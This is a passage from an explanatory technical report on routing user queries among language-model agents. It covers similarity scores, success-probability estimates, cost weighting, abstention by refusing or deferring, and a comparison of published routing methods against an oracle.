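# Routing queries to language model agents, and refusing or deferring when none is capable enough

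## What is decided when a query is routed?

Query routing means deciding which of several agents should handle a query, or that none should. An agent is a language model (a program that generates text, and can operate other software by generating commands) together with its instructions, tools and permissions, treated as one unit. The available agents are called the pool, and the component that reads each query and makes the decision is called the router. Routing is useful when agents differ in skill and price. For example, a small model costs less than a large one and can answer a greeting, but it may fail at queries that need several steps of reasoning.

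A firm's internal assistant might have three agents. The tax agent can search tax law and run a calculator. The coding agent can read and change the firm's software. The general agent has no tools and handles letters, summaries and everyday office questions. An employee types, "I inherited shares in two countries and sold them all last year. How much tax do I owe, and where?"

### Choosing an agent

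A cheap way to match the query to an agent is to compare wordings. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a program computes from a text so that texts alike in meaning get nearby vectors. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the employee's query has the embedding q = (2, 1, 2) and the tax agent's description has t = (2, 2, 1). The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

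cos(q, t) = (q · t) / (|q| |t|) = (2·2 + 1·2 + 2·1) / (3 · 3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. If the general agent's description has the embedding (0, 3, 4), its similarity to the query is 11/15, or about 0.73. A coding agent at (1, −2, 2) gets 4/9, or about 0.44. Similarity-based routing therefore picks the tax agent, which scored 0.89. Other versions compare the query with example queries, or with past queries whose results the system has recorded. *Doing More with Less*, a June 2026 survey of routing methods by Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, gives the premise behind comparing queries, which is that similar queries should go to the same model. That premise is an assumption about agents. The cosine measures only how similar the texts are, so a score of 0.89 does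 not mean that the tax agent has an 89% chance of calculating the tax correctly.

The quantity that matters is the success probability. Write x for the query, a for an agent and A for the pool of K agents. Then p(a, x) is the chance that agent a handles x correctly under stated conditions, such as a given set of tools, a time limit and a standard of correctness. It is a probability even for one fixed query, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The cost c(a, x) may cover the price of the computation, the user's wait or the energy consumed. Varangot-Reille and colleagues write the router's task in two ways. It can look for the agent with the highest score among those whose cost stays within a budget, or it can subtract the cost from the score. With success probability as the score, and leaving the budget aside, the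 subtracting version is:

a\*(x) = the agent a in A with the highest value of V(a, x) = p(a, x) − λ c(a, x)

Here λ sets how much success the operator will give up to save one unit of cost. No router knows p(a, x), so in practice it puts an estimate in its place. With invented figures for the employee's query, and costs in euros, the choice looks like this:

| Agent | Cosine similarity | Success probability | Cost | Value at λ = 1 | Value at λ = 2 |
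|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| General | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Coding | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.50 |

At λ = 1, the tax agent scores slightly higher than the general agent and gets the query. If the operator gives money twice as much weight (λ = 2), the same query goes to the general agent, which will probably get it wrong.

The router can make this choice before any agent has answered, or after seeing a first answer. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) uses "routing" only for a single decision on the incoming query, and "cascade" for a system that starts with a small, fast model, estimates the quality of its answer, and moves up to a larger model only if the answer looks insufficient. A cascade has more information because it can inspect an actual answer, but it also uses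 compute on every answer it discards.

Researchers often compare real routers with an imaginary one. An oracle router sees in advance which agents will succeed on each query and always picks one of those, if there is one. Let y(a, x) be 1 if agent a succeeded on query x in a recorded test and 0 if it failed. The oracle's accuracy over n queries is then

(1/n) Σ max over a of y(a, x)

which is simply the share of queries that at least one agent got right. Say that the firm tests its agents on 100 old queries, and the tax agent gets 40 right, the coding agent 35 and the general agent 50, while 20 queries defeat all three. The oracle scores 80, and no router that picks one agent per query can beat that on the same records. Part of the ceiling may be luck, though. If three agents each have a 50% chance on some query, independently of one another, then no router can expect better than 50% on it,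 yet at least one of the three will succeed in 87.5% of trials, and the oracle collects the credit each time.

### Choosing none

On the 20 queries that no agent answers correctly, even the oracle returns a wrong answer if it must pick an agent, and so does routing by the formula above. Suppose the employee adds that the shares passed through a family trust in a third country, and the success probabilities fall to 0.08 for the tax agent, 0.05 for the general agent and 0.02 for the coding agent. At λ = 1 and the same costs, the general agent has the highest value, 0.03, because it costs less than the tax agent. The query therefore goes to an agent with a 95% chance of failing.

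Neither of the formulas that Varangot-Reille and colleagues give includes an option to pick nobody. Adding it takes two more actions. The router can refuse, which means telling the user that the system will not handle the query, or it can defer, which means passing the query to a human, a stronger system or a general fallback service. Abstaining covers both. The router now chooses from A together with {refuse, defer}, and it abstains whenever

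max over a of V(a, x) < max( V(refuse, x), V(defer, x) )

The right-hand side depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with giving no answer or taking up an expert's time. The formula for V(a, x) also needs a penalty for wrong answers, because it currently gives a wrong answer at least as much value as no answer.

A router that only chooses among agents can rely on a ranking, but one that can also abstain needs to know how good the best agent is in absolute terms. Some well-known routers do not estimate this. RouteLLM, described in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, chooses between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one by estimating the probability that the strong model's answer will beat the weak one's. It learns to do this largely from people's votes between pairs of answers. Both answers could be wrong even when the estimate is 0.9. An early formulation by Shnitzer and colleagues,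 also in that survey, suits abstention better because it predicts separately for each model whether that model will answer the query correctly. This gives an estimate of p(a, x) for every model in the pool.

A router may abstain for four different reasons. The query may be off topic, meaning outside every agent's subject, as when the employee asks how much worming medicine to give a dog. It may be too hard, meaning within an agent's subject but beyond its ability, as with the family trust. It may be underspecified, such as "How much do I owe?" on its own, which lacks facts that any answerer would need, and the natural response is to ask for them. Or it may be forbidden, meaning the system should not help even though it could, as with a request to hide the share sale from the tax office.

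From here on, this report covers off-topic and too-hard queries, because only these involve a mismatch between the query and the pool of agents. Underspecified and forbidden queries come up only where experiments mix them with the rest. A router that compares the text of a query with the agents' descriptions has a chance of catching the off-topic dog question, which is probably far from all of them. The too-hard trust question is so close to the tax agent's description that the router has no basis for rejecting it. An agent may also be able to answer an off-topic query, since the language model behind the tax agent may well know the correct dose.

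### From algorithms to agents

The problem is older than language models. In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice posed the algorithm selection problem, which is to find the mapping from a set of problem instances to a set of algorithms that gives the best overall performance on a given measure. Algorithm selection worked well on logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems, where one solver can finish in seconds on an instance that stalls another. An early success, SATzilla, predicted how each solver would perform on an instance and ran the one with the best prediction. Selection helps only if no single algorithm is best on every instance.

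Researchers began applying the idea to language models in 2023, and most of the resulting methods try to select the most cost-effective model, according to Varangot-Reille and colleagues. They distinguish routing from the mixture-of-experts design, in which a gate inside one neural network sends each input to some of its subnetworks. The gate and the experts are trained together, and the set of experts stays fixed after training. A router chooses among separate, existing systems, and this pool can change from week to week.

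Routing among agents is more recent and involves choosing more than a model. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra powers the Pro setting in ordinary ChatGPT chats, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. It also powers "dots", which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe as always-on agents that have their own cloud computer and work through the apps the user connects, within limits the user sets. A router that recorded only the model's name could not distinguish between the two. Tools and permissions directly affect p(a, x). Even the best model cannot work out the tax without access to the employee's brokerage statements.

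Agents also act, and some actions are hard to undo. ChatGPT Work, another product in the release notes, can fill in forms on websites where the user has signed in, and asks for confirmation before it completes a payment or a reservation. The wrong agent may change a file or send a message before anyone reads its answer, so the cost term has to cover side effects as well as computation. Cascades are also riskier with agents than with models, because discarding a model's weak first answer wastes only some time and money, while an agent's first attempt may leave changes that have to be cleaned up.

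*AgentGate* (Cheng, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a router with a registry that lists each agent's name, a text description of its capability, and the arguments it requires. A retrieval step first narrows the registry to a few candidates. The router then picks one of four actions: call one agent, plan a sequence of several, respond directly, or escalate, which here means rejecting or deferring the query for reasons of safety, privacy, authorization or policy. It responds directly to small talk and to queries for which no suitable candidate exists. If the router's confidence falls below a threshold, a stronger remote model makes the routing decision again.

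That gives the router two ways to call no agent, whereas most formulations allow none. But the boundary cases that Cheng and colleagues name are "unsupported, ambiguous, or sensitive queries", roughly those that are off-topic, underspecified or forbidden. They do not list queries that are too hard for the agents, and it is difficult to see how the router would spot these, because an agent's registry entry does not record how often the agent succeeds. The stronger remote model would have the same problem, since it would use the same entries. "No suitable candidate" also applies only to the candidates the router considered. A suitable agent may be missing from the registry, which Cheng and colleagues do not assume is complete, or the retrieval step may have dropped it.

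### The router in ChatGPT

The router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 probably had the largest audience. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presented it as a way to spare users from choosing a model. It chose between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones, based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router was continually trained on how often users switched models by hand, which responses people preferred, and measured correctness. Only correctness bears directly on p(a, x); the other signals measure what people like, which may not be the right answer. The published description does not include an option to withhold a query from both models. OpenAI relied on the models' own safety training to handle forbidden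 content.

OpenAI has since removed much of this router. In December 2025 it ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for users on the free and cheap Go plans, a change that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed to cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* regretted the change, arguing that with AI a faster answer is often a worse one. The system card had already announced a plan to merge the two models' capabilities into one model. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), a single model took over both quick answers and deeper reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers in August 2026, with a slider for how much thought goes into each response, while free users got a button marked "Think".

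By October 2026, ChatGPT's quick setting, Instant, no longer switched to a higher thinking level automatically on the Plus and Pro plans, even if the user asked it to think harder. OpenAI could still switch automatically for safety. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, the same is true in company and university workspaces, unless the workspace has a special configuration for medical questions. On the Business plan, ChatGPT can still add reasoning automatically, under a setting that users control.

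On most plans, the user now decides how much computation to use on a question. Users probably know better than any router how much the answer matters to them, but they are less able to judge whether the quick setting will answer correctly.

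## How can a system represent what each agent can do?

A router uses stored data about each agent to estimate p(a, x), the chance that agent a handles query x correctly, or some substitute for it. This data is the agent's capability representation, which may be a paragraph of text, a set of example queries, a record of past results or a vector. The choice of representation affects how much work it takes to add an agent to the pool. It also determines whether the router's score is related to actual success, because only some representations are based on checked answers.

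The difference lies in the labels attached to the data. An assignment label records which agent a query is meant for. A success label records whether a given agent got a given query right. For two of the agents in the firm's assistant, the labels might look like this:

| Query | Assignment label | Tax agent correct? | General agent correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on selling shares in one company | Tax | Yes | Yes |
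| Tax on inherited shares in two countries | Tax | Yes | No |
| The same, with the shares in a family trust | Tax | No | No |
| A polite letter to the tax office | General | Yes | Yes |

The first three queries have the same assignment label, although both agents can answer the first and neither can answer the third. A router trained only on assignment labels will send all three to the tax agent. The success labels show that the cheaper general agent could have answered the first query, and that the third query, about a family trust, should have gone to a human.

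### Text descriptions

The easiest representation to build is a description of the agent in words, such as the one that gave the firm's tax agent a cosine similarity of 0.89. It requires no example queries or test results. To add an agent, the operator writes a description or copies the developer's, then computes one embedding. The score measures how similar the description and the query are as texts.

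General-purpose embedding models learn from ordinary text, and few of their training pairs match a request with something that can carry it out. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Embedding Models for Agent Capability Retrieval*, tried to address this for online marketplaces that list agents and "skills" (reusable packages of instructions and tools). They wrote a capability profile for each entry, a short text drawn from its public listing, and fine-tuned three embedding models on pairs of a query and a suitable profile. The training data contained no examples of unsuitable profiles, so the profiles from other pairs served as wrong answers, even those of agents that could have handled the query.

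Fine-tuning improved the models' results on two catalogues not used in training. On MuleRun, a marketplace with 59 agents in the test, the best of the three models ranked the intended agent first for 77.8% of queries, up from 72.1% before fine-tuning. On 50 skills from another marketplace, ClawHub, the same model improved from 66.7% to 77.0%. One model that had not been fine-tuned did about as well with a skill's name and short description as with the full listing, which was 2.6 times as long.

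GPT-5.4 wrote 20 queries for each ClawHub skill after reading the skill's profile. The correct answer to each query was the skill it was written for. Chen and colleagues point out that they did not test whether the chosen entry could complete the task. Their profiles also leave out permissions, which affect an agent's chance of success.

### Example queries

Example queries can show the limits of an agent's job in more detail than a description can. Park and Zhang (2025), in *AgentRec*, used this idea to build a router for eight agents, which covered tech support, cooking, math, gaming, therapy, reading, health, and fitness. Real queries were too expensive to collect, so they had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write 1,250 one-sentence prompts for each agent. They kept 2,000 of the resulting 10,000 prompts for testing.

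An off-the-shelf embedding model mixed together the prompts for different agents. Park and Zhang fine-tuned it on triplets, each containing two prompts for the same agent and one for a different agent. Training moved the embeddings of the first two closer together and the third further away. They used 6,000 prompts for this step and another 2,000 for a reward model. The reward model scored the embedding model's choices in a further round of training, which was meant to bring those choices closer to human expectations.

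A language model first rewrites the user's prompt as a single sentence, because the embedding model was designed for sentences. The router embeds the sentence and computes its cosine similarity to 1,000 stored examples for each agent. It turns each agent's 1,000 similarities into one score and sends the prompt to the agent with the highest score. The process takes less than 300 milliseconds.

The rule for combining the similarities made an enormous difference. Taking each agent's single nearest example gave the right agent for only 32.55% of test prompts. The ordinary mean of all the similarities reached 90.05%, and the geometric mean 61.05%. The best rule, at 92.2%, was a generalised mean with p = 200. For similarities s₁ to sₙ, this is

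M = ( (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

With p = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as p grows it approaches the largest similarity. Park and Zhang then take the logarithm, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Four invented examples per agent show how the rules differ. The query is "How do I eat well?", and the gaming agent has one stray example about keeping a game character well fed.

| Agent | Similarities | Largest | Mean | Geometric mean | p = 200 |
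|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.900, 0.900, 0.900, 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.899 |
| Fitness | 0.750, 0.750, 0.750, 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.750 |
| Gaming | 0.902, 0.100, 0.100, 0.100 | 0.902 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.896 |

Routing by the nearest example sends the query to the gaming agent. The ordinary and geometric means both send it to the fitness agent, because an unrelated example, perhaps about booking a blood test, lowers the health agent's average. Only the mean with p = 200 selects the health agent. Raising a number to the 200th power magnifies small differences, but 0.900 to that power is still 64% of 0.902 to that power, so three examples at 0.900 outweigh one at 0.902 by nearly two to one. Examples at 0.750 shrink by a factor of about 10¹⁶ relative to the nearest one. With a high p, an agent's score therefore depends on its nearest examples together and hardly at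 all on the rest.

The improvement is oddly large, though. With 1,000 examples and p = 200, the generalised mean is at most about 3.4% below the largest similarity. This assumes that no similarity is strongly negative, since an even p makes −0.9 count as much as 0.9. The two rules can therefore disagree only when two agents' nearest examples are almost equally near the prompt. Yet their accuracies differed by 60 percentage points, so they must have disagreed on at least 60% of the test prompts. Park and Zhang do not explain why near-ties were so common. Some of the generated prompts may have been so generic that they suited several agents.

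The right agent for a query is also sometimes unclear. A version of the embedding model without the reward-model training reached 93.55%, but it sent "how do I eat well?" to the fitness agent. Park and Zhang considered this an obvious error and preferred the version that reached 92.2%. Their final router sends "How do I sleep well?" to the therapy agent, though the health agent would also have been a defensible choice.

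More importantly, Park and Zhang never ran the eight agents. The 92.2% is the share of prompts that reached the agent they were written for, so it would be the same even if every agent answered incorrectly. Their router also can't decline to choose an agent. It would send a question about how much worming medicine to give a dog to one of the eight, most likely the health agent.

Adding a ninth agent requires example prompts, which a language model can generate cheaply, and an embedding of each prompt. The operator could keep the existing embedding model or retrain it. Retraining took Park and Zhang about 20 minutes on a single graphics card. The score measures how closely a query resembles queries someone intended for the agent.

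### Past results

If the operator has run the agents on old queries and graded the answers, the router can look up how each agent did on the queries most like the new one. This is the k-nearest-neighbour estimate:

p̂(a, x) = (1/k) Σ y(a, xᵢ), summed over the k past queries nearest to x

As before, y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The hat marks an estimate. With k = 5, if the tax agent got three of the nearest queries right and the general agent got one, their estimates are 0.6 and 0.2. These estimates can replace p(a, x) directly in the router's value formula. The router still uses an embedding to find the nearest queries, but the score comes from graded answers.

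Unlike the AgentRec score, this estimate can be low for every agent at once. If all the agents failed on all five neighbours, every estimate is 0 and the router has a reason to abstain. This evidence is weak when k is small, since an agent that succeeds 30% of the time still fails five times in a row about one time in six. A larger k reduces this noise but includes queries that are less like the new one.

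The main cost is in grading. Every new agent has to answer the stored queries, and someone or something has to mark the answers. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, designed a method called UniRoute for pools that change often. Their starting point is a correctness vector, which lists a model's right and wrong answers on a small, fixed set of validation prompts. Two models with similar vectors have similar strengths, whoever built them. But with 1,000 or more prompts in the set, a router can start fitting accidents of individual prompts, so UniRoute averages over groups:

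1. Embed a large collection of prompts, which need no answers or grades, and sort them into clusters of similar prompts.
2. Assign each validation prompt to the nearest cluster.
3. Run each model on the validation prompts and record its error rate in every cluster. These error rates form the model's vector.
4. For a new query, find the nearest cluster and choose the model with the lowest sum of error rate and weighted cost.

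Suppose 20 of the firm's validation prompts fall in a cluster about taxes and the tax agent gets 14 right. Its error rate there is 0.30, so its estimated success probability is 0.70 for every query in the cluster. A new model needs only step 3. It has to answer the validation prompts, but the router doesn't need retraining. If the prompts come from a standard benchmark, the model's results may already exist.

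This scheme gives a crude estimate for a query near the border between two clusters. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore also let a query belong partly to several clusters, with a learned function setting the shares. Suppose a query is 80% in the tax cluster and 20% in a cluster about letters, and the tax agent's success rates in them are 0.70 and 0.60. The estimate is then 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.68. Learning the shares requires graded answers from some models, but not from models that join the pool later.

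Jitkrittum and colleagues also prove a bound on the extra errors that clustering can cause. They compare the ideal router, which knows each model's error probability on every query, with the best possible router that knows only each model's error rate per cluster. The second router's extra errors are at most the average, over queries, of the largest gap between any model's error rate in the query's cluster and its error probability on that query. The bound is useful only if those gaps are small. If the tax agent has a 0.08 chance of answering the family trust question correctly, an estimate of 0.70 from the tax cluster is badly wrong, however many prompts the firm has graded.

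### Learned vectors

A table of past results has a row for each model and a column for each query. Methods that learn vectors look for a compact pattern in the table and use it to predict the missing entries. In *EmbedLLM*, Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran 112 openly available models on 36,054 questions from ten test sets and recorded whether each of the roughly four million answers was right. They then learned one vector for each model and a function that turns any question's text embedding into a vector of the same length as the model vectors.

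To predict a result, EmbedLLM multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, takes a weighted sum z of the products, and converts z into a probability of success with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For example, if a model has the vector (2, 1) and a question has the vector (1, −1), the products are 2 and −1. If both weights are 1, z is 1 and the predicted probability is about 0.73. Training adjusts all the vectors and weights to fit the recorded answers, penalising confident mistakes heavily. This is a form of matrix factorisation, the technique behind many film recommendation systems, with models in place of viewers and questions in place of films. On unseen questions, EmbedLLM predicted success slightly more accurately than a nearest-neighbour method.

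The vectors reflect some general traits. For example, models specialised for coding ended up near one another, although nobody had labelled them as coding models. But the method identifies each model only by an index number, so a 113th model has no vector until it has answered a good number of questions. As Jitkrittum and colleagues note, the operator would then have to recompute the vectors or find a way to update the factorisation incrementally.

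Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IRT-Router*, took their formula from item response theory, a branch of psychology that estimates people's abilities from test answers. The models are the people taking the test and the queries are the questions. In the simpler of their two versions, the predicted success probability is

p̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−d · θ + b))

θ is the model's ability and b is the query's difficulty. The discrimination d determines how sharply the prediction rises with ability. In the router, θ and d are each vectors of 25 numbers, but the formula is easier to follow with one. Compare a strong model with θ = 2 and a weak one with θ = 0. On a query with d = 1 and b = 1, their predicted chances are 0.73 and 0.27. On a query with d = 3 and b = 3, they are 0.95 and 0.05. A model with θ = 1 has an even chance on both queries, but the second separates the strong model from the weak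 one far better. It is therefore the query on which paying for the strong model is worth most.

The formula does not guarantee that these quantities behave as their names suggest. Item response theory assumes that more ability never lowers the chance of a correct answer. In this version of the router, the discrimination numbers can be negative, and where one is, the prediction falls as ability rises. There is also little evidence that b measures difficulty. Song and colleagues show two mathematics problems for which it agrees with the official difficulty levels.

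IRT-Router computes a model's ability from a text profile of its developer, release date and main features. It learns to do this from the graded answers of 20 models. In principle, a new model then needs only a profile, so adding one takes as little work as in a router based on descriptions. Song and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was not among the 20. In 67% of cases, the router correctly forecast whether the model's answer would be correct. That figure is hard to judge alone, because always forecasting success would score the same on a model that answers two thirds of the questions correctly. A clearer measure is how often the router gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. It did so for about 62% of such pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so a text profile is apparently a poor substitute for running the model.

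*RouterDC* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also learns from graded answers, but the score it assigns each model is not a success probability. It gave each of seven models a learned vector and trained a small language model to embed queries in the same space. For an open-ended training query, each model produced several answers and was graded by the share that were correct. Training pulled the query's embedding towards the vectors of the three best models and pushed it away from those of the worst models, if they got less than half right. A second training objective kept similar queries close together, because they could otherwise go to different models.

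Chen, Jiang and colleagues designed RouterDC to improve on an earlier router, Zooter. As Moslem and Kelleher describe it, Zooter learned from the scores of a reward model, a program that can rate answers without being given the correct one. Zooter was trained to match the full distribution of scores across the models, so when several models did well on a query, they split the probability and the router got only a weak signal that any of them was good. RouterDC only has to place the query near the models that do well on it.

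The result is useful for choosing a model but not for deciding when to abstain. RouterDC turns its similarities into selection probabilities that always add up to 1. If there are three models, all equally near the query, each gets a probability of one third, whether all three would succeed or all three would fail. Training also loses the absolute level of success, even though it uses graded answers. It sets no minimum score for a positive example, so when every model does badly on a query, the three least bad still count as good choices.

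### Skill profiles

A learned vector is hard to interpret, which is a problem if an operator wants to know why the router chose an agent. Skill profiles instead split capability into named parts. *InferenceDynamics* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list the capabilities and areas of knowledge each query demands, in order of importance. The capabilities come from seven fixed categories, such as reasoning, coding and following instructions. The language model names the areas of knowledge in its own words, and the method merges near-synonyms and groups rare areas as "Other".

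The router runs each candidate model on 20 datasets. A model's score on an item is its average result over the queries that list that item. Each item on a query's list gets half the weight of the one above it. If the employee's question calls for tax law first and securities second, tax law gets 2/3 of the weight and securities 1/3. The router adds up each model's weighted scores for knowledge, does the same for capabilities, and picks the model with the highest total. Adding a new model requires running it on the datasets, but no training.

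These totals come from recorded successes, but they are not success probabilities either, because the router also applies the weights when it computes a model's score for an item. A model that got every query right would score only 1/3 for tax law if tax law always came second of two items. The reduction is the same for every model, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it does make a threshold such as "abstain below 0.5" meaningless.

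Lv and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Query Memorization*, use profiles to search past results instead. They argue that routers based on embeddings memorise the surface of queries and do badly on unfamiliar ones. Their system, DecoR, first profiles a query by the skills it requires, the fields of knowledge it draws on, and its difficulty on a scale from 0 to 3. A small language model writes this profile after training on examples written by GPT-5 and reviewed by three doctoral students. DecoR then compares the profile with those of past queries. For skills and knowledge separately, it divides the number of items the two queries share by the number that appear in either, then adds the two results. It reduces the sum by a quarter for each level by which the past query was easier.

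Suppose the employee's question needs calculation and legal research, draws on tax law and securities, and has difficulty 3. A past query that needed only calculation and tax law, at difficulty 1, shares one of the two skills and one of the two fields. This gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which the two-level gap in difficulty halves to 0.5, just enough to pass Lv and Sun's threshold. From the past queries that pass, DecoR keeps up to three with the highest embedding similarity and has a language model discard any that are not comparable. It then chooses a candidate model based on each one's average results on the remaining queries.

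Unlike most of these methods, DecoR has a plan for queries that match no past records. It sends them to a strong default model, so it defers but never refuses. When comparable records do exist, however, DecoR picks one of the models even if the logs show that all of them nearly always fail on such queries. This is because it first rescales the models' average results so that the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1, which makes averages of 0.05 and 0.10 look the same as averages of 0.50 and 1.00. The difficulty level does not help, because it comes from reading the query rather than from how often models failed on it.

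An operator can also write the profile by hand. In *RouteRec*, Zhou, Kalmykov and Feng (2026) studied five agents that recommend films, four of them conventional programs and one a language model. They described each agent with 12 numbers for traits such as the kind of data it uses, whether it can follow instructions, and its speed and cost. The router used the quality of the agents' recommendations to learn which profiles suited which kinds of request. Among the four conventional agents, a vector that only identified each agent worked about as well. In a small, fixed pool, the router can learn each agent's strengths from results, and a description adds little. Hand-written profiles might help with an agent that has no results yet, but Zhou and colleagues did not test that.

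### Success labels for agents

Most of the methods that learn from success route between bare language models, which answer test questions without tools. The two methods for general-purpose agents, AgentRec and the marketplace retrieval of Chen and colleagues, learn from assignment labels instead. RouteRec does learn from agents' success, but its agents only rank films, which are simple to grade. Zhou and colleagues withheld one film from each user's history and checked whether it appeared high in the agent's list.

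The work needed to collect success labels probably explains much of this pattern. A generated prompt already has an assignment label, because it was written for a known agent. For success labels, every agent must attempt every query, and each result must be graded. With AgentRec's eight agents and 10,000 prompts, that would mean 80,000 runs. EmbedLLM could collect four million success labels because its questions came with answer keys. A question like "How do I sleep well?" has no answer key. A language model can grade the responses instead, as Shi and colleagues had one do for one of their benchmarks, but the labels are then only as reliable as that model's judgments.

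An agent's actions can have lasting effects, so the operator needs a safe copy of the working environment for test runs. Test results also go out of date when someone changes the agent's tools or permissions, even if the language model stays the same. If the firm gives the tax agent access to brokerage statements, the agent's earlier failures on share sales are no longer a fair record of what it can do, and the firm has to run the tests again.

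## How accurately do routers choose, and what limits them?

Researchers usually report that their new routing method beats earlier ones, but they rarely compare the methods on the same queries, models and embeddings. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 methods under the same conditions. The leading methods were almost equally accurate, and all of them were far less accurate than an oracle router, which is told in advance which models will succeed.

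### One ceiling for 21 methods

The 21 methods include nearest-neighbour estimates, clusters, learned vectors, item response theory and RouterDC. Lu and colleagues ran them on five benchmarks, each containing queries and graded answers from every model in a pool. Four already existed and have pools of 10 to 112 models. Lu and colleagues built the fifth, Nine-by-30k, from about 31,000 questions in 57 collections, with answers from nine models. They also used six embedding models, in case a result depended on one of them. They ignored cost in the main comparison. A router's accuracy was the average score of the answers from the models it chose, with partial credit on some tasks.

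| Method | Nine-by-30k (%) | EmbedLLM's questions (%) | Average of all five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zooter | 68.38 | 67.51 | 77.01 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 68.36 | 67.16 | 76.95 |
| Clusters, as in UniRoute | 68.38 | 66.67 | 76.78 |
| EmbedLLM | 67.81 | 66.05 | 76.38 |
| RouterDC | 67.54 | 58.16 | 73.84 |
| IRT-Router | 66.49 | 52.06 | 72.37 |

The top five methods on each benchmark were only 0.22 percentage points apart on average, and Lu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among those they could compare. The nearest-neighbour method, one of the simplest, was in the top three on every benchmark. But even the best combination of method and embedding model was 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, depending on the benchmark.

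RouterDC did worse than its predecessor, Zooter, partly because this comparison kept the embedding models fixed, while RouterDC normally trains its own. When Lu and colleagues let eight of the routers train their embedding models, RouterDC became the best of them on two benchmarks, but it beat the nearest-neighbour method by less than 0.2 points.

In some pools, routing hardly beats using one model for everything. On RouterBench, IRT-Router scored 80.27% with each of four embedding models, which suggests that it sent every query to the same model, probably the strongest. The leading routers scored about 80.4%. Routing helped more on EmbedLLM's questions, with a pool of 112 models. The oracle scored 37.2 points above the best single model and 29.4 points above the best router, so the best router beat the best single model by about 8 points.

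### Why routers miss the right model

Lu and colleagues' explanation is that routers mostly learn how good each model is overall, and little about which model will succeed on a particular query. In the firm's test on 100 old queries, a router that based its choices only on each agent's average score would send every query to the general agent and score 50, compared with the oracle's 80. To close that gap, a router has to identify the 30 queries that the general agent gets wrong and another agent gets right.

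Queries that few models can answer account for most of the gap to the oracle on the real benchmarks too. Lu and colleagues called a query hard if at most three models answered it correctly, or at most 33 in the pool of 112. Hard queries made up 14% of Nine-by-30k but produced 65% of the gap, and between 53% and 81% across the five benchmarks. On Nine-by-30k, the routers picked a wrong model for about 66% of the hard queries and 7% of the easy ones. The nearest-neighbour method got 34% of the hard queries right, which is not much better than the 33% expected from picking at random when three of the nine models can answer.

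The routers' choices fit this explanation. They picked each model about as often on hard queries as on queries in general, and favored the model with the best overall record far more than any other. The models that could answer the hard queries were spread much more evenly across the pool.

Some pairs of routers chose different models on as many as 70% of queries, yet the typical difference in accuracy between two routers was only 0.3 to 0.6 points. When two routers disagreed, the models they chose were usually both right or both wrong. If only one model was right, the two routers were about equally likely to have chosen it.

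This may also be why nearest-neighbour methods do so well. In a test with a larger set of training queries, the nearest-neighbour method averaged each model's results over 750 neighbours. An average over that many queries shows how well a model handles a broad type of question, not the specific query, and the more elaborate methods evidently learn little more than this. Recognising a query's subject is not enough to match the oracle, either. Among the reading and question-answering queries in Nine-by-30k, the best router was still 15.6 points below it.

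### More data, and the role of luck

A router might do better with more training examples, so Lu and colleagues expanded the training set of Nine-by-30k from 23,027 queries to 302,371, about 13 times as many, and had all nine models answer the new queries. They also tried an embedding model three times the size, and fine-tuned the embedding models for routing instead of leaving them fixed.

More data, fine-tuning and a larger embedding model together raised the average accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points, from 68.14% to 69.38%. More data alone added 0.47 points, fine-tuning alone 0.42 and the larger embedding model alone 0.13. The routers remained 13.27 points below the oracle on average. The nearest-neighbour method also reached 69.4% with the extra data and the larger embedding model but no fine-tuning.

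The oracle gets credit for lucky answers, but these seem to explain little of the gap. Lu and colleagues collected ten answers from each model to each of the 5,000 test queries, and counted a model as correct on a query if most of its answers were. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, leaving 93% of its lead over the best router, which had scored 68.4%.

One-off lucky answers therefore explain little of the gap, but a majority vote does not remove luck completely. If three agents each have a 50% chance of answering a query correctly, at least one will be right in six or more of ten attempts in about 76% of trials. A fairer ceiling would be the success rate of the best model on each query, averaged over all queries. Lu and colleagues do not report this figure, which could be lower than 81.7%.

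Some consistent successes may be unpredictable as well. A model that always guesses B on a certain multiple-choice question, and happens to be right, will pass the ten-answer test, but a router may have no way to learn this from other queries. Better routing could therefore probably close less than 13 points of the gap, though nobody has measured how much less.

### Queries that defeat every model

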